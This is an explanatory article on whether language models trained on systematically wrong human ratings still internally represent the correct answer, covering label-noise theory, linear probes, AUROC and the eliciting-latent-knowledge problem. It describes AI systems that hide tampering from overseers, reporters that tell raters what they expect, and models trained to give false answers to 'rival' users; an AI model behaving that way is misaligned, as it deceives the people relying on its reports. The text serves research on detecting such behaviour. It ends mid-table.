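# Do models trained on corrupted human feedback internally represent the uncorrupted target?

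## The question and the terms it needs

Much of the training of modern AI models relies on human judgement. People label examples, rate a model's answers or pick the better of two, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match their judgements. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. Raters make mistakes, and AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the reasons. A model that fits the ratings closely may fit the mistakes too. At a lecture covered by Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the related point that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

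The target is the function that the feedback should teach, such as whether an answer is correct. Corrupted feedback consists of labels, ratings or rewards that differ from the target on some inputs. A model trained on corrupted feedback may repeat the raters' wrong answers but still represent the target internally, in which case someone could in principle extract it. Alternatively, training may have erased the target, or the model may never have represented it.

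### An example: the negation rule

Natural language inference is a standard test of language understanding. A system reads a text, the premise, and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In the large datasets for this task, crowd workers write a hypothesis for each requested label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that the workers relied on habits. They often wrote contradictions using negation, which made "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strong signs of that class. Using such cues, a simple classifier that never saw the premise labelled 67% of one dataset correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common class.

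Gururangan and colleagues stress that the habits skewed the sample of sentences without making any individual label wrong. But suppose that raters adopt the habit as a rule. They can answer only "follows" or "contradicts", and they choose "contradicts" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation word. Otherwise they read carefully and judge correctly. One premise in the dataset describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The first two hypotheses below come from the dataset; the third is made up.

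| Hypothesis | Target | Raters' label |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | follows | follows |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | contradicts | contradicts |
| The woman is not alone. | follows | contradicts |

The third label is a systematic error, meaning that features of the input predict it. Anyone who knows the rule can tell in advance which pairs the raters will get wrong. If the raters instead mislabeled one pair in twenty, regardless of what the sentences said, the error would be random. A random error may be more likely for one true class than for the other, but within a class it is equally likely for every input.

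Systematic errors of this kind can be rare and hard to notice. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that in MultiNLI, another inference dataset, only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples (about 0.7%) pair an entailed hypothesis with one of four negation words. A model could copy the raters' rule perfectly and lose almost no overall accuracy, so a test for the target has to score the negation cases separately. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used such a rule in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, training models on wrong labels that depended only on whether the hypothesis contained one of six negation words.

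### Where the target could come from

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Human ratings usually come later, in fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. Here those examples are the raters' labels. In RLHF, developers often first train a reward model to predict the score a human would give, then train the main model to earn high scores from it. If the negation rule has shaped the raters' scores, the reward model can learn the rule and pass it on to every model trained against it.

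This order of events is the main reason to expect that a model might still represent the uncorrupted target. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a strong pretrained model should already have good representations of many of the tasks people care about, so feedback only has to bring out an ability the model already has. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) provides some evidence for this in the case of ratings, reporting that pretrained models already encode information about which answers people prefer.

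*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a toy model of why learning to predict words could lead a language model to represent truth, even though so much text is false. Each training text states two facts in a row, and in a small share of the texts the facts are corrupted. A false first statement therefore makes a false second one more likely. A model that registers whether the text is reliable will predict the second fact better, so ordinary next-word training favours an internal marker for truth. Real text is far messier, and the argument does not guarantee that a model will represent any particular target. For example, a small model may never have learned to tell entailment from contradiction.

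### Activations, probes and scores

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. These numbers are the activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as its input and predicts some property, while the network itself stays fixed. Most probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability,

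$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the words of *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), such a probe tests whether a representation makes a label "accessible to a simple classifier".

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical method. For each question, the researchers take one correct and one incorrect answer. They run the question with each answer through the model and store each layer's activations at the last word fragment. They then fit a separate linear probe for every layer, keep the one that does best on a development set, and score it on new questions. The method doesn't use the model's own answer, so it is useful when that answer is suspect. For the negation example, the researchers would need some trusted labels, meaning labels known to be correct. The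 target is decodable if a probe fitted to these labels predicts it with above-chance accuracy on new pairs. Elicitation is the broader term for obtaining what a model already represents, either by getting the model to output it or by reading it with a probe.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two entailed hypotheses 0.9 and 0.4, and two contradicted ones 0.6 and 0.2. The entailed hypothesis scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the negation example, the AUROC can distinguish two kinds of probe if the test includes only hypotheses that contain a negation word. A probe that has learned only the raters' rule gives all of these the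 same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, while a probe that tracks the target ranks the entailed ones higher.

A high AUROC on an ordinary test set is weaker evidence than it looks. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early truthfulness probes failed on simple negations of their training statements, which suggests that they had found something that only correlated with truth. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two copies' activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.9997 in four of the five models. But fine-tuning left a strong trace in the activations whatever the data contained, and the AUROC fell to near chance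 on paraphrased questions. Zolfaghari did not set out to test whether the models still represented the right answers, and this near-perfect separation cannot show whether they did.

AUROC and accuracy also say little about how much of the damage a method has repaired. For that, researchers use the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Burns and colleagues introduced it for experiments in which a less capable model, the weak supervisor, supplies the labels for a more capable one, the strong student:

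$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the supervisor's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after fine-tuning on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% on the test, the strong model fine-tuned on correct labels scores 90%, and the student trained on the supervisor's labels scores 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, meaning the student has closed half the gap. Mallen and colleagues apply the same formula to the AUROC of probes, taking the floor from probes trained on the wrong labels and the ceiling from probes trained on the correct labels.

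A PGR of 1 means only that a method has reached the ceiling, which may be low. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal. On a dataset about book authors, where both were 0.64, Mallen and colleagues got PGRs from −23.80 to 5.38, depending on the probing method.

### Four possible results

Suppose that, after training on the raters' labels, the model is given a new negation pair, such as the loading dock and "The woman is not alone". It may answer "follows". In that case it has learned the task from the labels, or could already do it after pretraining, and has not adopted the exception. Accuracy on the negation cases shows this directly, so no probe is needed.

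Even if the model answers "contradicts", its activations may still distinguish between hypotheses that follow and hypotheses that do not. The error then arises in the readout, the later part of the computation that turns what the model represents into an answer. Before running their experiments, Mallen and colleagues described one way this could happen, which they call the "chameleon" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model keeps a central representation of the truth in every context, but its output departs from that representation to suit the context. A probe placed at a point in the computation before this departure would recover the right answer.

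However, a probe can also succeed by computing the target itself. The activations have to carry the premise and the hypothesis in some form, and a powerful enough classifier could work out the entailment from them. The same classifier might have done as well on the raw text, so we could learn nothing from its success about what the model had computed. A linear probe can compute less, which is a large part of its appeal, but using one does not rule the problem out.

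Finally, fine-tuning may have overwritten the target, in which case a probe fitted to trusted labels stays near 0.5 on the negation cases. This is hard to establish because a linear probe can also fail if the model represents the target in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover, or if the researchers had too few trusted labels to find it.

How to get correct answers from a model depends on which of these cases holds. If the model has not learned the raters' errors, it is ready to use. If only the readout is wrong, a probe or a little further training may be enough. A probe that computes the answer itself, rather than reading it from the model, is no better than a new classifier trained on the same trusted labels, and it will probably fail on the questions nobody could label. If the model no longer represents the target, it has to learn it again. The case may also vary within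 a single model, which could follow the negation rule on hard sentences but not on easy ones.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) contains the best-known statement of the problem. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and judge whether the diamond is safe. Under some plans, the footage looks fine only because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering, although no viewer could see it. The predictor's knowledge of the tampering is latent knowledge. A more ordinary example, which Christiano uses in a talk announcement posted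 by Gerlach, is a video model that infers the positions and speeds of objects because this helps it predict the next frame.

To extract this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?". People train it on cases where they are confident of the answer. The authors describe two idealised reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms, and so gives the answer that a person should believe. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the same footage and actions, and gives that as its answer.

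In the negation example, a direct translator reports the relation between premise and hypothesis as the model represents it, so it answers "follows" for the woman who is not alone. A human simulator predicts the rater's answer, which is "contradicts" because of the word "not". The two agree on every pair that the raters judge correctly, but the simulator matches the labels better where the raters err, which is relevant to which one training will favour. A simulator can still be built on a predictor that fully represents the truth, so copied errors alone do not show that the model fails to represent the uncorrupted target.

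Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate both ideas formally. They generalize the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator may be a program or a panel. They also distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model treats as most probable. A direct translator is honest, but it matches the target only where the model's picture of the world is correct.

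That condition is most likely to hold where the model has more expertise than its raters. AISI's problem statement on systematic human error starts from this case, and also assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle establish. In one of its examples, a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading the code whether it will run. Unlike raters who have followed the negation rule, these judges cannot correct their labels by rereading more carefully.

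Most of the remedies AISI suggests would improve the feedback itself: weighting raters by their confidence, pooling several opinions, giving raters an AI assistant, or letting two strong models argue in front of a judge. They belong to scalable oversight, the effort to reward the right behaviour on tasks that people cannot efficiently check. Drawing the target out of the model instead requires raters to be right only on the cases they can check. For all the others, it depends on the model having represented the answer.

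## Random and systematic errors: when the labels alone determine the target

Corrupted labels sometimes still contain enough information to work out the target without looking inside the model. If raters pick the wrong answer at random one time in five, their mistakes average out over many labels. This doesn't happen when they all follow the negation rule, however many labels are collected. Research on learning from noisy labels has made this difference precise.

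### Three models of label error

The central object in that research is the transition matrix T. Its entry in row i and column j is the chance that an item of true class i receives the label j:

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i,\, x),$$

where x is the input, y its true class and ỹ the label in the data. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, describe the usual versions. In symmetric noise, all K classes have the same error rate, and the wrong labels fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes. In class-dependent noise, the rates can differ between classes. People may take trucks for automobiles more often than they take frogs for deer, but every truck runs the same risk. Both of these are random errors. In input-dependent noise the matrix changes with x, which allows for systematic errors. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning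 Possible* (2020) explains why this is so much harder: a method now has to estimate K² functions of the input, where class-dependent noise involves only K² constants.

The negation rule has one matrix for hypotheses without a negation word and another for hypotheses with one. With the classes in the order "follows", "contradicts", they are

$$T_{\text{without}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{with}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

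The two rows of the second matrix are identical, so the label carries no information about the true class.

### What random errors leave intact

Take two classes, 1 and 0, and let η be the probability that an input belongs to class 1. It might be 0.8 for a blurred photo that could show either of two animals. Raters turn a true 1 into a 0 with probability ρ₁, and a true 0 into a 1 with probability ρ₀. The probability of seeing the label 1 is then

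$$\tilde{\eta} = (1-\rho_1)\,\eta + \rho_0\,(1-\eta) = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,\eta.$$

With 30% symmetric flips, the blurred photo gets the label 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. That is lower than 0.8, but the majority label is still right. The same holds for every other input, because when symmetric flips are below 50%, the observed rate is above one half exactly when η is. A model that learns these label frequencies and outputs the more likely class will give the same answers as one trained on correct labels.

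The tolerance for wrong labels grows with the number of classes. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues show that with K classes, symmetric noise leaves the best answer unchanged until the share of wrong labels reaches (K − 1)/K (90% for ten classes). When they trained a small network on images of handwritten digits with uniformly flipped labels, its test accuracy stayed near the best possible up to about that point and then collapsed. They also prove that symmetric noise is the only kind that is harmless for every classification problem. If the input always determines the true class, the noise only has to leave that class as the most common label for each input.

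Unequal error rates can change the decision. Suppose raters mislabel 45% of ones and 5% of zeros. The blurred photo now gets the label 1 with probability 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, so the majority label is wrong. Only inputs with η above 0.9 still get a majority of ones. But the observed rate of ones still rises linearly with η as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1, so the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that a different threshold, (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2, restores the correct decisions. Here it is 0.30, the observed rate for an input with η = 0.5.

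### Correcting the loss

The repair can also take place during training. A loss function scores how bad a prediction is for a given label, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Natarajan and colleagues replace the usual loss ℓ with a combination that has the right average once the random flips are taken into account. For an item labelled 1, it is

$$\tilde{\ell}(1) = \frac{(1-\rho_0)\,\ell(1) - \rho_1\,\ell(0)}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1},$$

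and the formula for the label 0 swaps the roles of the classes. With the rates above, the loss for a label of 1 becomes 1.9ℓ(1) − 0.9ℓ(0), and for a label of 0 it becomes 1.1ℓ(0) − 0.1ℓ(1). A true 1 keeps its label 55% of the time, so its average loss is 0.55 × [1.9ℓ(1) − 0.9ℓ(0)] + 0.45 × [1.1ℓ(0) − 0.1ℓ(1)]. The ℓ(0) terms cancel and exactly ℓ(1) remains. This costs data, because the weights grow as ρ₀ + ρ₁ approaches 1, and larger weights make the average less stable.

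*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to many classes and deep networks. Its "backward" correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T, the matrix of error rates. Its "forward" correction multiplies the model's predicted probabilities of the true classes by T to get predicted label frequencies, then compares those with the labels. After training, the user drops T and keeps the model's own predictions.

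They tested both on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, they changed 60% of the labels in five classes to that of a similar class, such as from truck to automobile, so most labels in those classes were wrong. The figures below are test accuracies in percent under the heaviest class-dependent noise.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
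|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, ordinary loss | 90.1 | 68.5 |
| Corrupted labels, ordinary loss | 53.6 | 17.1 |
| Corrupted labels, forward correction, true matrix | 87.6 | 68.4 |
| Corrupted labels, forward correction, estimated matrix | 77.6 | 15.9 |

With the true matrix, the correction repairs nearly all the damage, even though the majority label is often wrong. But the matrix is hard to find. Patrini and colleagues rely on "perfect examples", inputs that certainly belong to one class. If a photo is certainly a truck, any variation in its labels comes from the raters, so its label frequencies are the truck row of T. They first train a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they then find an input to which the network gives a very high probability of that class, and use the network's predicted label frequencies for that input as the row. Finally, they train again using the resulting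 matrix. The estimate failed on CIFAR-100 under heavy noise, perhaps because there are few images per class.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out that a known noise transition matrix T determines the true class probabilities, but when neither is known, many combinations of the two fit the same labels. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know error rates a bottleneck and proposes a loss that doesn't require them. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) estimates T from noisy labels alone, but still assumes that the errors depend only on the class.

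### Two targets, one set of labels

*How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) represents labels with input-dependent errors as a function g(x) of the input. Suppose the target is f, and raters give the label g(x), which differs from f(x) on some inputs. Every input would get the same label if the target were g and the raters never erred, so more data cannot distinguish the two cases.

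In the negation example, f is "the hypothesis follows from the premise" and g is "the hypothesis follows from the premise and contains no negation word". The labels fit both equally well. Someone who reads English will find g an odd target because they know what the task is for.

The same ambiguity arises when labels vary at random. A model's parameters are identifiable if different values always produce different data. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) describes an input that receives the label 1 with probability 0.7. The input could belong to class 1 with probability 1, with raters wrong 30% of the time. It could also belong to class 1 with probability 0.7, with raters mislabeling 10% of ones and 23.3% of zeros, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 is also 0.7.

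Zhu and colleagues calculate how much this can reduce accuracy. Let K be the number of classes and ε the share of inputs on which the most common label may be wrong. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the noisy labels has an error rate at least (K − 1)/K × ε higher than that of the best possible classifier, however many labels it has. For two classes, that is half of ε, the same as guessing at random on those inputs. Ordinary training that ignores the noise comes close to this limit, with an excess error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. A more sophisticated algorithm can therefore do much better only if its extra assumptions are true.

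### Repeated labels and other assumptions

One remedy is to collect several labels for each item. In the example from Liu and colleagues, three independent raters all answer 1 with probability 0.7³, or 34%, if the input certainly belongs to class 1. Under the other explanation, they all answer 1 with probability 51%, because the item is usually a true 1 that raters recognise easily. Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify T(x). *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) makes weaker assumptions and requires 2K − 1 labels per item for K classes, which is three for two classes but 1,999 for 1,000 classes.

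The theorem from Liu and colleagues requires the labels to be independent given the input and its true class. It also requires them to be informative, which for two classes means that the two rows of T(x) differ. Under the negation rule the rows are the same, so a hundred raters provide no more information than one. Even when both conditions hold, the labels identify the answer only up to swapping the names of the classes. Resolving this ambiguity requires assuming that raters are right more often than wrong on that input, and a systematic error can make this assumption false. AISI's suggestion of pooling several opinions has the same limit, because pooling removes only the errors that raters do not share.

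Other methods use labels from similar inputs. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume that the closer two inputs are, the more similar their transition matrices should be. If an image and its two nearest neighbours also share a true class, their three labels can be treated as repeated labels of one image. Liu and colleagues report that more than 99% of images share a true class with their two nearest neighbours when similarity is measured using a network trained on correct labels, but only around 80% do when the network was trained on noisy ones. Sentences are harder to match this way. "The woman is alone" is a near neighbour of "The woman is not alone" by most measures, yet it has the opposite true class and raters judge it correctly.

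Knowing what causes the errors helps more. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) splits the input into a part that determines the true class and a part that contributes to the errors, and proves that the transition matrix is identifiable if a method can recover the second part. An answer's length could belong to the second part if it sways raters without affecting correctness. Negation doesn't fit this split well, because "not" misleads the raters and also changes whether the hypothesis follows.

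### Comparisons between answers

RLHF usually relies on comparisons: a rater sees answers A and B and picks one. The standard model gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(A) - r(B),$$

with σ the same squeezing function as in a linear probe. If raters then reverse their choice at random with probability e, the observed probability is

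$$(1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,[1-\sigma(\Delta)] = e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

For e below one half, this probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when A has the higher reward, so flips preserve the order of the two answers but shrink the apparent gap between their rewards. With Δ = 1, the better answer would win 73% of comparisons without flips, but it wins only 64% with e = 0.2. A reward model fitted to that pair without allowing for flips would give a gap of about 0.57.

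Adding raters does not correct a shared preference for length. Suppose A is a correct answer of 100 words with reward 2, and B is a wrong answer of 300 words with reward 1. Raters unknowingly add 0.01 per word, so they act as if A were worth 3 and B worth 4. They pick A with probability σ(−1), or 27%, where the target would give 73%. More raters would only make the estimate of that 27% more precise. People who really value length at 0.01 per word and never make a mistake would produce the same data, so this is the problem of f and g again. Comparing only answers of equal length would cancel the bonus, but someone would first have to suspect that length affects the ratings.

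*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this verbosity bias and a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data. It suggests controlled comparisons to address length bias, and fact-checking and expert labels to address fluency bias. All of these add information that the original ratings lacked.

### How people err in practice

The best measurements come from images, where researchers can check the labels. Wei and colleagues had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, relabel each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Single labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and taking a majority vote reduced this to 9%. They also built a deliberately hard set by choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, and 40% of its labels were wrong. That is below the roughly 44% expected if mistakes were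 independent and equally likely on every image, so the mistakes cluster on certain images.

Differences between classes could explain some of the clustering, so Wei and colleagues divided the images of each class into five groups by appearance and compared the workers' errors in each group with artificial errors drawn from the same average matrix. The patterns differed far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), so the human errors depended on the image as well as its class. This dependence lowered accuracy on the hard set, where a network trained with the ordinary loss reached 77.7%, 9 points less than with artificial errors from the same matrix. Forward correction raised accuracy only to 79.8%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with human and artificial errors differed by about one point or less. Some of the "errors" there were also debatable, such as the label "man" for a man holding a flatfish.

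Patrini and colleagues got a similar result on a million shop photographs of clothes with unreliable labels. They computed T from 50,000 images that had both correct and noisy labels, yet forward correction improved accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 correct labels alone gave 75.2%. One likely reason is that a single matrix poorly describes how clothes are mislabeled.

A model can still learn the true classes when errors depend on the input, however, if the correct label remains the most likely one for most inputs. Zhu and colleagues estimate that, in the CIFAR-10 set with 40% wrong labels, the most likely human label differs from the true class on at most about 4% of images. They fitted a linear classifier to the noisy labels, without correction, using features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The classifier reached 95.7% accuracy. The 4% figure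 is itself estimated from linear classifiers on those features, and it applies to photographs that most people can recognise. The share could be much larger on questions beyond the raters' expertise.

Preference data rarely come with a correct answer, so studies mostly measure consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. If each person had a fixed preference and reversed it at random with probability e, this would correspond to e = 0.2, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Disagreement rates can overstate how often people contradict each other. When annotators compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), they gave the same verdict in 44% of cases and opposite verdicts in 10%, while in the remaining 46% one of them declared a tie.

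Averages over many raters can be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, split its ratings into random halves and found that the overall preferences matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. But a bias shared by all raters would appear in both halves, so this agreement is no evidence that the preferences are correct.

There is less evidence on which biases matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session systematically distort the labels, and proposes ways to audit for this. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no correlation between people's choices and either the sentiment of an answer (0.017) or its politeness (−0.007), so not every surface feature sways raters, at least on its own. Even a strong correlation would have been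 hard to interpret, since raters might favor a feature out of bias or because better answers tend to have it.

Sometimes there may be no single target to recover. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that raters can disagree because a question is ambiguous or because they hold different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether even a single rater always has a stable preference for the label to record.

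### What can break the tie

When raters share a rule, something other than their labels must determine the choice between f and g. One candidate is the model's inductive bias, the kinds of function that its architecture and training favour. Li and colleagues hypothesise that a network is more robust to label errors when its architecture suits the target better than it suits the errors. Inductive bias can also work against the target, since spotting a negation word is far easier than judging entailment.

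Pretraining is another candidate because a language model may already represent entailment before it sees any ratings. Similarly, DINOv2 had useful features before Zhu and colleagues fitted their classifier.

The remaining option is outside information, such as a trusted label or a description of the raters' habit. A single trusted label of "follows" for "The woman is not alone" rules out g, but not other exceptions that nobody has thought to check.

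## What counts as representing the target

When the labels fit both the target and the raters' rule, what a model already represents may determine which one it learns. But "the model represents the target" can mean several things, from a weak claim about probes to a strong claim about how the model arrives at its answers. The table lists four versions, roughly in that order, for a model trained by raters who follow the negation rule.

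| Claim | What it means in the negation example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe fitted to correct labels separates hypotheses that follow from those that do not | A test on new pairs, and controls showing that the probe did not work out the answer itself |
| Carries over to the errors | A probe fitted only on pairs without a negation word, which the raters judged correctly, also ranks the negation pairs correctly | Trusted labels for some negation pairs, at least for testing |
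| Stable | The probe still works with other phrasings, topics and layers | One fixed probe scored in many settings |
| Used | The model's answers depend on what the probe reads | Changes to the activations that change the answers |

Recovering the target depends mostly on whether a probe also works on cases that raters get wrong, because people usually have correct labels only for cases that raters can judge. A probe can extract information that the model doesn't use.

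### Did the probe read the answer or work it out?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave probes a control task with random labels to measure how much of a task a probe learns by itself. The real task was to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can only get these tags right by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

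On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real task.

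A control task has to assign its random labels to something that recurs in the test data, as words do. Random labels for whole premise-hypothesis pairs would be useless, since no probe could predict them for new pairs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt the idea. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's chain of reasoning will lead to a successful answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The probes' AUROC was 0.26 to 0.28 higher than this control's on average, so they used more than position. In the negation example, one could shuffle the correct labels among hypotheses that contain the same negation word. A probe that relied on the word alone would do about as well on the shuffled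 labels as on the real ones.

Control tasks also have a weakness, because they depend on the assumption that the activations cannot contain the random labels in any useful form, so all success must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on a control task. By that measure it was the least selective method compared, though another test had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which accounts for the effort of learning them as well as the final accuracy.

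Another control replaces the network's weights with random numbers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this to Llama-3.1-8B and fitted four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes on the trained model therefore depended on something produced by pretraining, though not necessarily a representation of truth.

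A probe may also pick up features visible in the text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logical arguments and then predicted which conclusions were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, gave an AUROC of 0.947, while probes on the activations gave 0.818. The models' mistakes were often fragments or unfinished conclusions, so a probe could do well there without finding any hidden knowledge.

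### The sum or the digits?

Arithmetic allows a more direct test of whether a probe reads an answer or computes it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the small model Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers, such as 652 + 185. They chose 800 problems, half of which the model got wrong, and trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum from the model's activations at the equals sign. In the last layers, several kinds of probe were right more than 90% of the time, so they must have been right on many of the problems the model got wrong.

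But the activations also contain the two numbers being added, and a probe might have learned to add them. Sun and colleagues therefore fitted probes to layer 5, near the start of the network, and recovered the individual digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes that did the addition themselves should have succeeded at this layer too, but the probes for the sum became accurate only much deeper in the network.

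This is evidence against the idea that the probes compute the sum entirely by themselves. It doesn't show that the model holds a finished correct answer, because the later layers might put the digits into a form that makes the last step of the addition easy for a probe to learn. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the sum that the model itself fails to decode fully.

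The study also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that the answer is missing, because a different probe may find it. A probe that predicted the digit as a single weighted sum of the activations did poorly at every layer, but one that computed a separate weighted sum for each of the ten digits succeeded, as did a probe designed for digits arranged in a circle.

### The truth or the required answer?

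A probe that passes all these controls could still be tracking either the target or the raters' label if it was fitted only on inputs where the feedback was right, because the two are identical there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite bit.

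| Secret bit | User | Truth | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | rival | 1 | 0 |

In the main version, the model replies with one letter for 0 and another for 1. Each prompt gives a new code for which letter means which, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the next letter.

On ally trials, fitting a probe for the truth and fitting one for the required answer involve the same activations and the same labels. The result is one probe with two possible names. Let s₁ be its score on a random rival trial whose secret bit is 1, and s₀ its score on a random rival trial whose secret bit is 0. As a detector of truth, with ties counted as half, it has

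$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0).$$

For a rival, the required answer is 1 exactly when the secret bit is 0, so the positive and negative cases trade places:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0).$$

Either s₁ is higher, s₀ is higher, or they are equal, so the two AUROCs add up to 1. For example, suppose the probe gives 0.2 and 0.7 to two rival trials with bit 1, and 0.4 and 0.9 to two with bit 0. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in one of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the required answer.

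Jayabahu trained several models to play the game by rewarding the required answers, and simply instructed others to deceive rivals. The table gives the AUROC for truth on new rival trials, using final-layer activations.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
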